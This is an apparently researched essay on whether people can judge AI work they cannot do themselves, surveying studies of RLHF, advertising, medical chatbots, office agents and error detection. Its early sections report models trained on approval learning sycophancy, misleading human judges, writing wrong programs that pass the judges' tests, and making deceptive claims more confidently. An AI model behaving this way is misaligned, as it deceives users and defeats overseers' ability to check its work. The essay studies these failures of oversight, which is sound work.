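Si and colleagues used a 2024 model, so their results are weak evidence about how good AI ideas are now. But *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI-generated economics research still trailed human research by 2.23 standard deviations on the quality of ideas and by 0.90 on execution. The correlation between idea quality and execution was only 0.098, so a reader who judges the idea behind an economics paper by its execution will learn almost nothing about the idea.

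Researchers can run the experiments instead of relying on judgement. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) summarises newer work by Si and colleagues, who built a system that automatically tests ideas for training language models. A search that used the test results beat their baselines. When they instead trained a language model to produce ideas that scored well, its ideas could become much less varied. In the model above, the tests raise r, but training on them can reduce the number of truly different drafts to choose from.

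### What happens when a system learns from judges who cannot check?

Developers also use people's ratings to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in choosing among finished drafts, because the system can learn to produce whatever causes them.

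Shapira and colleagues work out how this happens with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users when they are wrong. In their idealised version of training, the process multiplies each possible answer's probability by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A higher β means that training favours high-reward answers more strongly. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20 per cent of its answers, and biased raters lead the reward model to give those answers one extra point. If all the answers would otherwise earn the same reward, the share that agree rises to about 40 per cent when β is 1, 65 per cent when it is 2 and 83 per cent when it is 3.

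The raters' bias stays the same, and only the pressure changes. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this preference shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also show that if the model almost never agrees with false beliefs to begin with, there is little agreement to amplify.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the models with RLHF, then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after the training. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten.

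After training, the judges approved more answers, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The judges also got worse at spotting mistakes:

| Set-up | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | All verdicts mistaken, before | All verdicts mistaken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
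| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first set-up, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time. The share of correct answers barely changed, so a user who accepted every answer would have done about as well after the training as before it. Users who relied on telling right answers from wrong ones would have done worse.

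In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available, because they had noticed that people usually checked programs with two or three simple tests. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test the judges wrote, and they were harder to read. The judges spent slightly longer on these programs and still made more mistakes.

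The judges' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only at 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two judges would have been only about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The judges therefore shared many mistakes, so adding more judges of the same kind would not have helped much. Training can also exploit shared mistakes.

These numbers need a large caveat. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering task. During training, the model saw only the start of each story, which in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was.

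Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward training with a newer model, full stories and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed at about 50 per cent in the original training. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific set-up or the programming training, but they found that the original code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

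The criticism means that Wen and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. But the flaw makes the study almost the right experiment for the narrower question of what happens when the judge cannot check the answers. A reward model that had never seen the story could not check them, and the system it trained became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. When the reward model could see the story, training made the system more accurate. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained their models on true correctness instead of simulated approval, the models improved and, when wrong, misled people far less often.

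Chandna and colleagues also distinguish paid raters from ordinary users, and they accept that training on users' feedback has already led commercial systems to mislead people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), one of several later studies of this kind of reward, tested two small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. It measured how often the models made a positive claim, such as that a product has some feature, when the claim was false or its truth was unknown. After training, the rate rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent when the truth was unknown and from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent when the claim was false.

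*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that models trained to win over simulated audiences in tasks including sales and social media gained slightly more approval but became much more deceptive. Simulated audiences may be easier to fool than real ones, or fooled by different things, so this is weaker evidence about people.

Training can also make wrong answers sound more confident. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) examined answers that were deceptive both before and after a model learned from people's preferences. The share that sounded highly committed rose from 5 to 40 per cent on one benchmark and from 8 to 37 per cent on another, although the model's reported belief in its answers hardly changed. A user who takes a hesitant tone as a warning would get far fewer warnings after the training. In the model of choosing, that user's r would fall even if the answers were no worse.

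Training for approval can avoid this outcome. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased its bad behaviour, because honest and dishonest persuasion earned the same reward. When the researchers gave the model explicit guidance on strategy, started from a stronger model and included honesty and similar aims in the reward, it behaved better and was also more persuasive. Someone still has to recognise dishonest persuasion to design such a reward, but that can be a specialist working for the developer, and every user could benefit from the specialist's judgement without having the same skill.

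## Do people get better results from AI work they could not have done themselves?

People often get better results with AI, but these are also often worse than the AI system would have achieved without them. To measure both effects, researchers need an outcome that does not depend on the user's opinion of the work, such as clicks on an advert or a business's profits, and they need to compare the person alone, the AI system alone, and the two together. Few experiments include all three, so researchers can often say that AI helped people, but not whether it would have done better without them.

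### Advertisements

Clicks on an online advert don't depend on what its maker thought of it. Researchers at New York University and Emory University used clicks to compare beauty-product adverts made by human experts, experts' adverts edited by an AI system, and adverts the system made from scratch. The adverts made entirely by AI got up to 19 per cent more clicks per showing than the experts' adverts, according to NYU Stern's summary of the study, *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025).

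A shop owner with no eye for design would have got the same clicks by running the same adverts. She could also have seen from the click counts which ones worked, even if she didn't understand why.

AI edits to experts' adverts brought no significant improvement, according to the paper's abstract in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025). An earlier version by Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues, *The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2024), found the same pattern. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, overstated the result by reporting that the edited adverts did worse than the originals.

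Editing meant changing part of an existing picture, such as the background or a face. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that viewers found the edited pictures less realistic. Kahn points out that the researchers did not have human experts edit the AI's adverts, so nobody knows whether that would have improved them.

Dataïads, a company that sells AI advertising software, reports that the online test had 105,999 showings across ten versions. The click rate was 3.73 per cent for the experts' adverts and 4.44 per cent for the AI's. If each version was shown equally often, this gap of 0.71 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.27, so it is probably not chance. But "up to 19 per cent" suggests that the AI's click rate comes from the best of several AI-made versions, and selecting the best result tends to overstate how good that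 version is.

Better pictures may not benefit the advertiser. When the adverts disclosed that AI had helped make them, their click rate fell by about 31.5 per cent. *AI in Disguise* (Netzer, 2026) compared 4,633 AI-made and human-made adverts that the same advertisers ran under identical conditions. The AI images got more clicks, but only when they did not look AI-made. An advertiser who cannot tell when an image looks AI-made could therefore pick the wrong one.

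More clicks also don't necessarily mean more sales. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) describes a comparison of human-made and AI-made adverts, using a measure from the research firm Ipsos that predicts short-term sales. Human-made adverts averaged 11 points above the benchmark and AI-made ones five points below it. AI did best when the brief was simple and about the product, and was weak at storytelling and emotion. The 19 per cent gain may therefore apply to pictures of shampoo but not to advertising in general.

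An advertiser with poor taste can also let a computer predict what other people will like. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, a paper in *Marketing Science*, describes an image generator combined with two models that help it find pictures that will perform well and suit the brand. In a live campaign for an outdoor activities company, its pictures got a higher average click rate than those made by a professional designer or by an AI system built only to make attractive pictures.

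### Medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that AI assessed medical scenarios far better alone than with a user. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Doctors had already agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

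Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2 per cent of the time, about the same as the control group. The gap was much larger for naming at least one relevant condition:

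| Stage | Share with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | about 69% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% |

The control group did better than the chatbot users here. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The second row is about 26 percentage points lower than the first, largely because participants did not tell the chatbot enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

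Participants lost at least another 34 points when they chose what to put in their answers. Even if every relevant condition they named came from the chatbot, they kept a good suggestion only about half the time. On average, the chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct, while participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were correct. Participants therefore chose only slightly better than at random.

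If participants had copied down everything the chatbot mentioned, they would have named a relevant condition about 69 per cent of the time. The scoring made this easy because it did not penalise wrong guesses, but a real patient can't act on every possible diagnosis at once.

One scenario described a sudden, severe headache caused by bleeding around the brain. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces GPT-4o's replies to two participants. GPT-4o told one to go to the emergency room and the other to rest in a dark, quiet room. Bean and colleagues cite this as an example of a model responding inconsistently to very similar messages. But the statistics blog StatsChat (2026) points out that the participant who got the bad advice had not mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign.

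Patients can't be expected to know which details matter, and StatsChat adds that doctors learn what to ask them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which doctors read the referral letters of 80 new outpatients and questioned them. For 66 of the patients, this was enough to reach the diagnosis that was eventually accepted. A chatbot that asked good questions could recover some of what users leave out, and *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) identifies such questioning as a key part of health chatbot design.

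Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, much more often than real people but much less often than the models working from the full scenario. So real people's questions and choices seem to explain much of the gap between people and the models, but not all of it.

The study took place between August and October 2024, and its models are now far out of date, so its figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of a current chatbot's medical advice. Users may still leave out an important symptom or ignore a correct suggestion, and Bean and colleagues warn that better scores on medical tests may not fix this.

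Some medical training may not be enough to prevent these problems. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small randomised trial, found that teams of students who could consult a language model decided no faster or more accurately than teams who couldn't. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer. Observers thought that poorly worded questions and too much reliance on the model might have contributed.

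### Business advice and consulting

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) tested whether AI advice improved the revenue and profit of 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some owners got an adviser based on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp, and the others got a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference. But owners whose businesses were doing well at the start did about 15 per cent better with it, and those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8 per cent worse.

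Judging from the chat logs, the weaker owners seem to have asked for help with harder problems. They may also have been worse at choosing which advice to follow, or had less money to carry it out. The experiment had no businesses run by AI alone, so it can't show whether the owners wasted good advice or the advice was bad for them.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of the 758 consultants they studied at Boston Consulting Group. In one set of tasks, the consultants invented a new shoe and planned how to sell it. Graders rated the work of those with GPT-4 more than 40 per cent higher than the work of those without it. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier task improved by 43 per cent, and those in the top half by 17 per cent.

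The other task was a business case that the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with it. On the shoe task, by contrast, consultants with AI did better than those without it. The researchers did not include GPT-4 working alone in the comparison.

GPT-4 is also out of date, and a current model might solve that business case easily. But a user who can't tell which tasks a model is bad at could make the same mistake on some other task.

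### Office work with a recent assistant

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) provides much newer evidence, from tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It simulates office jobs in which a person or an AI agent spends a day dealing with email, files and colleagues, who are played by language models. Each task has a list of checks, which are things the worker must or must not do. In one task, a television programming director has to reschedule a show but must not offer an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager agrees. A language model grades the checks, and human reviewers who did not see its verdicts agreed with it 93.1 per cent of the time.

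In the main human study, 21 American professionals in business and finance each worked through the same eight tasks, usually four with an AI assistant and four without. The assistant was Astra 6, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Another 33 people, all with the assistant, did three tasks each from a different set of 28. The table compares them with AI agents working alone:

| | Checks met, 8 tasks | Days with every check met, 8 tasks | Checks met, 28 tasks | Days with every check met, 28 tasks |
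|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 39.6% | 6.2% | not tested | not tested |
| People with Astra 6 | 59.6% | 24.4% | 58.7% | 19.8% |
| Astra 6 alone | 70.0% | 8.6% | 85.0% | 46.5% |
| Astra 6.2 alone | 79.1% | 54.0% | 93.7% | 76.9% |

The assistant raised the share of checks people met by an average of 20.2 percentage points, and 19 of the 21 improved. But they still met fewer checks than Astra 6 did alone.

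These people had little idea how well they had done. After each day they estimated their own score, and their estimates had almost no correlation with their real scores (0.01) and were 27 points too high on average. Even so, the assistant made their work much better. In a survey of 55 of them at the end, 18 said they had caught one of its mistakes.

On the eight tasks, people with Astra 6 met every check on more days than Astra 6 did alone, although they met fewer checks overall. Barres and colleagues chose these tasks partly because AI models mostly failed them on judgement. A single bad decision, such as the premature offer to the advertiser, makes the whole day fail, and people may have prevented some of these decisions. But Astra 6 did each of the eight tasks only three times, so its 8.6 per cent is about two successful days. On the other 28 tasks, Astra 6 did better alone on both measures.

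The comparison is also unfair to the people. They were new to the company, and their clock ran at eight times normal speed. Their assistant could not open spreadsheets or documents, which Astra 6 could do when it worked alone. With more time and a better assistant, the pair might have come closer to the AI or overtaken it. The participants were experienced professionals, and the tasks needed no specialist knowledge, so the study provides less evidence about complete novices.

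### When does a user gain without being able to judge?

A user who can't judge the work can still gain if the system is better at the task than they are and most of its work reaches the finished product. The unedited adverts meet both conditions. So does much of the office work, because the AI did most or all of the work on 96 of the 173 days when people had an assistant. In the medical study, the chatbots had more medical knowledge than their users, but much of that knowledge never reached the final answers.

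This could also explain why weaker consultants gained the most while weaker business owners lost. A consultant could put GPT-4's ideas for a shoe straight into the finished document. A business owner had to decide which advice to follow and carry it out, so poor judgement could do more damage. The two studies differed in many other ways, though, so this is only a guess.

AI can make results worse when the system is worse than the user. In the business case, consultants who used GPT-4 were less accurate on a problem that most of them could have solved without it. So users who can't judge each piece of work need a track record showing that the system usually does that kind of work better than they do. Kahn describes a study of legal research by Vals AI, an AI evaluation company, in which lawyers scored 69 per cent, ChatGPT 74 per cent and the best specialist system 78 per cent. Someone who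 knows no law can use those scores to decide whether to rely on AI for similar questions.

An AI's good track record doesn't help if the user asks badly. A spell checker can get everything it needs from a poor speller's document, but a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention. The models in the medical study did very well when given complete scenarios, but this was a poor guide to the results real users would get from them.

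It is harder to say when a user should change what the system produces. Changes improve the result only if the user corrects more mistakes than they introduce, which a person with relevant expertise can sometimes do. Kahn describes a study in which doctors and ChatGPT together made better diagnoses than either did alone, but only when ChatGPT gave its diagnosis first and the doctors gave a second opinion. In the reverse order, the results were worse than ChatGPT's own.

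## How often do people catch the errors in AI work?

Whether a user's changes improve AI work depends partly on how many of its errors they catch. In most studies that measure this, people miss more than half. People miss errors for several reasons, but the argument that AI work cannot exceed its user's judgement relies on only one, the user's lack of knowledge.

### People and AI on the same questions

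The largest study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many typical of AI supervision. Some asked whether an AI agent's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Others tested facts, reasoning or knowledge of different cultures. Each question had a reference answer. In each of three conditions, a committee of three people answered the question, and their most common answer counted as the committee's verdict.

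In the first condition, people worked without AI help and never saw the AI's answer. Their committees were right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, working alone. The scores are close partly because Shi and colleagues left out sets of questions that were easy for a model, so the scores are weak evidence of how people compare with AI in general.

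People and AI often failed on different questions. The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of all questions, and the reverse happened on 15.5 per cent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0 per cent.

People can therefore find mistakes in the work of a system that is better than they are. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was slightly more accurate than the committees overall, but on seven of the eight sets of questions, the committees correctly answered more of the questions Sonnet got wrong than Gemini did, because the two models tended to fail on the same questions. On household tasks that named the objects and actions involved, the committees refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe requests that the committees accepted. The committees were also too cautious, refusing 15 safe requests that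 Sonnet accepted.

In the other two conditions, people had AI help. One group saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. For the other group, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The catch rate here is the share of the model's wrong answers on which the committee gave the right one:

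| Type of help | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help | Catch rate without help | Catch rate with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Pre-filled sub-questions (Gemini) | 62.5% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because people with help, whose answers had become more like the model's, also did better on the questions that the model got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini.

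One question shows how this could happen. An AI trading agent buys shares after repeated insider tips, and its report to its manager lists the tips among the information it used. The reference answer is that the report is not deceptive, because it discloses the role of the tips. All three people who worked alone got this right. Three others saw Sonnet's argument that the agent was trying to hide the true basis for the trade, and its argument that the agent had partly disclosed that basis. All three judged the report deceptive, although they were less confident than the people who had worked alone.

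Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not show that the models' help caused the changes. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that people were randomly assigned to them. They also compared people's answers with those the models gave when working alone, which could differ from the advice people saw. For example, the models could search the web for some factual questions when working alone, but not when helping. A few reference answers are doubtful, such as one that requires a robot to refuse to slice a potato without guidance.

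### When does review improve the work?

Suppose a user puts their own answer in place of the AI's every time. The work improves only if the errors they catch outnumber their false overrides, which are correct AI answers that they replace with wrong ones:

(share the AI gets wrong) × (catch rate) > (share the AI gets right) × (false override rate)

Replacing Sonnet's answers with those of the unaided committees would have lowered accuracy from 65.3 to 62.5 per cent. The change would have gained 12.7 points from corrected errors and lost 15.5 points from correct answers replaced with wrong ones. The lost points amount to 23.7 per cent of Sonnet's correct answers, which is the false override rate.

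A catch rate means little without the rate at which people override the AI's correct answers. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will catch about half of the AI's errors, but will also override about half of its correct answers.

As AI gets more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers they could change to wrong ones. If a system were right 95 per cent of the time and the committees corrected wrong answers and changed right ones at the same rates as before, then out of 1,000 answers they would correct about 18 of the 50 wrong ones and make about 225 of the 950 right ones wrong. Only about 74 per cent of the final answers would be right.

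The same calculation for all three conditions gives these approximate results:

| How people answered | Catch rate | False override rate | AI accuracy above which taking the human answer does harm | Accuracy of the human answers if the AI is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (compared with Sonnet) | 37% | 24% | 61% | 74% |
| With suggested answers (Sonnet) | 21% | 16% | 56% | 80% |
| With pre-filled sub-questions (Gemini) | 22% | 11% | 67% | 86% |

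Catching fewer errors can be worthwhile if people also reject fewer correct answers. People with pre-filled sub-questions caught fewer of Gemini's errors than people who worked alone, but they also overrode far fewer of its correct answers. They were about one point more accurate than Gemini. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, the people who deferred to it most would do best, but they would still do worse than someone who accepted every answer.

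Real rates will differ from these. If a better AI answered these particular questions, the two rates could not both stay the same, because the people who worked alone never saw the AI's answers and would still have been right 62.5 per cent of the time. The figure of 74 per cent describes an easier set of questions on which both rates happen to be unchanged.

Most reviewers also don't have to answer every question themselves, and can leave the AI's answer alone unless they are sure it is wrong. If the AI is 95 per cent accurate and reviewers catch 36.7 per cent of its errors, review helps as long as they spoil fewer than about one in 50 correct answers. A poor speller who changes a word only after looking it up could easily stay below that rate.

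For many other kinds of work, it is hard to know when to step in. Shi and colleagues tried to automate this decision with rules that mostly used the model's confidence, people's confidence or both. Across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of help, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always relying on either the people or the model, whichever was better overall.

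People may also catch a smaller share of errors as AI improves. The errors that remain may be harder to spot, and people may check less carefully when they rarely find any.

Finally, the condition treats all errors as equally bad. In the example with 1,000 answers, the committees make about 12 false overrides for every error they catch. That could still be worthwhile if the caught errors would have started fires and the false overrides only left some dishes unwashed.

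### Three reasons for missing an error

Suppose a poor speller approves an AI-written letter that contains the misspelling "seperate". They may not know the correct spelling, or they may know it but not have read the letter closely. They may also have noticed the spelling and decided that the AI was probably right.

People miss errors in AI work because they lack the knowledge to spot them, don't check, or are swayed by the AI's answer. Only the first cause concerns the limits of the user's judgement. The other two can affect an expert just as easily. A user who doesn't check may need more time or a better reason to care. One who is easily swayed could write down their own answer before seeing the AI's.

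We can't tell from a count of missed errors whether reviewers lacked the knowledge or the motivation to catch them. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026), a physician, describes a study in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information written by GPT-4o. They detected only 15.8 per cent of its hallucinations (false statements it had made up), and 13 per cent of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes were higher. This might suggest that they lacked knowledge rather than motivation, but the patients were simulated, so the stakes weren't real.

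#### Not knowing and not looking

Researchers can learn more by recording what people do when they check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, with code written by an AI agent. The code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a set of automatic checks in another two. In the other two, it had a silent defect: it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

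In one task, the program had to calculate what a member owed, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and a refund of the same size would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks and missed it or left it unfixed in 43. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got:

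| Where the checking stopped | Unfixed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

The six people in the first row clearly didn't look. The 14 in the last three rows probably lacked the knowledge they needed, since they put in the effort and still went wrong. The 23 in the second row could have failed for either reason. Some reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own code, perhaps because they didn't know what else to test or didn't care enough to think of something. One participant admitted putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. Another accepted code without understanding all of it. Lack of knowledge may therefore explain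 anywhere from about a third to most of these failures.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. These figures are rough, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they are what we would expect if the original argument were right. Experience with AI agents was not clearly associated with success.

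Attention seems to have mattered as well. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They were no more likely to check beyond the required minimum, but their checks were better targeted. They had little time to become better programmers, although they may have learned what kind of defect to expect.

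A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the difference could be much smaller than it looks. If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone reviewing a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, because almost every error will follow a long run of correct work.

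#### Being swayed

Another approach is to give AI help to a random half of a group. The two halves should have about the same knowledge on average, so something other than knowledge must explain a difference in their results.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, studied 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, look for mistakes in its code and data, and propose further tests of its findings. Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. The "AI-led" teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, the code or the data themselves.

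Teams without AI found an average of 1.70 major errors (errors that could affect the paper's claims), teams that could use ChatGPT found 0.74, and AI-led teams found 0.23. The errors were in other researchers' work, so the experiment did not test whether people catch an AI system's own mistakes. It suggests that AI help can make skilled people worse at finding errors.

A lack of knowledge can't explain the fall from 1.70 to 0.74, because teams were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT. The teams with ChatGPT may have read less of the code themselves, or they may have trusted ChatGPT when it found nothing wrong. The experiment can't show which. The AI-led teams' result is little evidence of what the researchers knew, since they were not supposed to look for errors themselves. It mainly reflects what ChatGPT could find in 2024, and a current model would probably find much more.

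On some tasks, the research teams with ChatGPT did about as well as those without it. They reproduced the published results 91 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the teams without it. They also found slightly more minor errors, though the difference in minor errors could easily be chance.

Trials with bad advice come closer to isolating the third cause. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes one in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received advice without errors, while the researchers deliberately inserted serious errors into the other group's advice. According to Ashoo, the physicians with flawed advice scored 76 per cent and the others 90 per cent.

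All of these physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, and they were still vulnerable. Ashoo writes that the training didn't change how much they deferred to the AI, but the trial can't show that because it had no untrained group.

The 14-point gap may also overstate the harm, because the comparison group had good advice rather than none. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students that included a group with no AI explanations. Compared with that group, misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement.

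In the most direct test of deference, people had all the knowledge they needed to grade correctly. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggested grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8, and the others saw only one, so the fair grade was 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had suggested the grade, and others that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

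A teacher who left the grade at 5 would be three points off. When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 if it was labelled as AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

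The label can't have changed what teachers knew about the exercise, so this effect is deference to AI. But it is quite small and appeared in only one direction. Teachers were also well short of the fair grade when they thought a colleague had made the suggestion. They may have been reluctant to move far from any suggested grade, or may not have read the marked answers closely. Some may have thought the five answers deserved different weights. No group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much suggestions in general swayed them.

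People can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, so they counted any overlapping evidence twice.

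#### How much is lack of knowledge?

Shi and colleagues' results suggest that, of every 100 questions Sonnet got wrong, committees working alone also got about 63 wrong. No AI answer had swayed these committees, so they either lacked the knowledge or didn't try hard enough. Committees that saw Sonnet's suggestions got about 79 wrong, including about 16 more errors that similar people avoided when working alone.

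If the groups were comparable, being swayed or looking less carefully explains about a fifth of the errors that people missed with Sonnet's help. Lack of knowledge could explain at most the remaining four-fifths. These proportions shouldn't be applied to other work, but they suggest that the problem described in the original argument is real and that better-informed users would still miss some errors.

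### Do people know when they have missed an error?

Users who miss errors could still limit the damage by asking someone else, if they knew when they couldn't judge the work themselves. Their confidence seems to be a poor guide to when that is. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed silent defect, participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had failed as when they had succeeded. The office workers in the CoworkerBench study were no better at judging how they had done.

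Asking several people helps only a little. Shi and colleagues measured how well agreement among the three committee members separated right verdicts from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement scored 0.64, while Sonnet's stated confidence in its own answers scored 0.73.

How carefully people think they have checked may be more informative. Dissanayake and colleagues also asked participants to rate this out of 5, and the average was 4.14 when they fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Some people tend to give higher ratings than others, so the best comparison is between two tasks by the same person. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. Participants also spent longer on tasks when they fixed the defect, with an average of 10.8 minutes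 compared with 5.8 when they didn't.

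## When is checking work easier than doing it?

People miss many errors in AI work, but almost anyone can easily check some answers. Suppose a user asks an AI system which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,051. To find them by hand, the user could try dividing 8,051 by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), but the first 22 would fail. If the system answers 83 and 97, the user can confirm the answer with one multiplication. The user doesn't need to know how the system found the numbers or be good at finding them.

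The difference becomes enormous with bigger numbers. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this. Factoring is a clear exception to the argument's first premise, that judging a kind of work takes the skill needed to do it.

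### Answers that come with a proof

Computer scientists put many problems like this in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

Suppose a bookkeeper receives £200 from a customer who has eight unpaid invoices, for £13, £22, £35, £48, £57, £71, £86 and £94. She wants to know whether some of them add up to exactly £200. There are 256 possible selections. An AI system suggests £22, £35, £57 and £86, and she adds them up to check. With 60 invoices there would be more than a billion billion selections, but checking one would still take at most 59 additions. Some methods are faster than trying every selection, but nobody knows one that is quick for every long list of large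 numbers.

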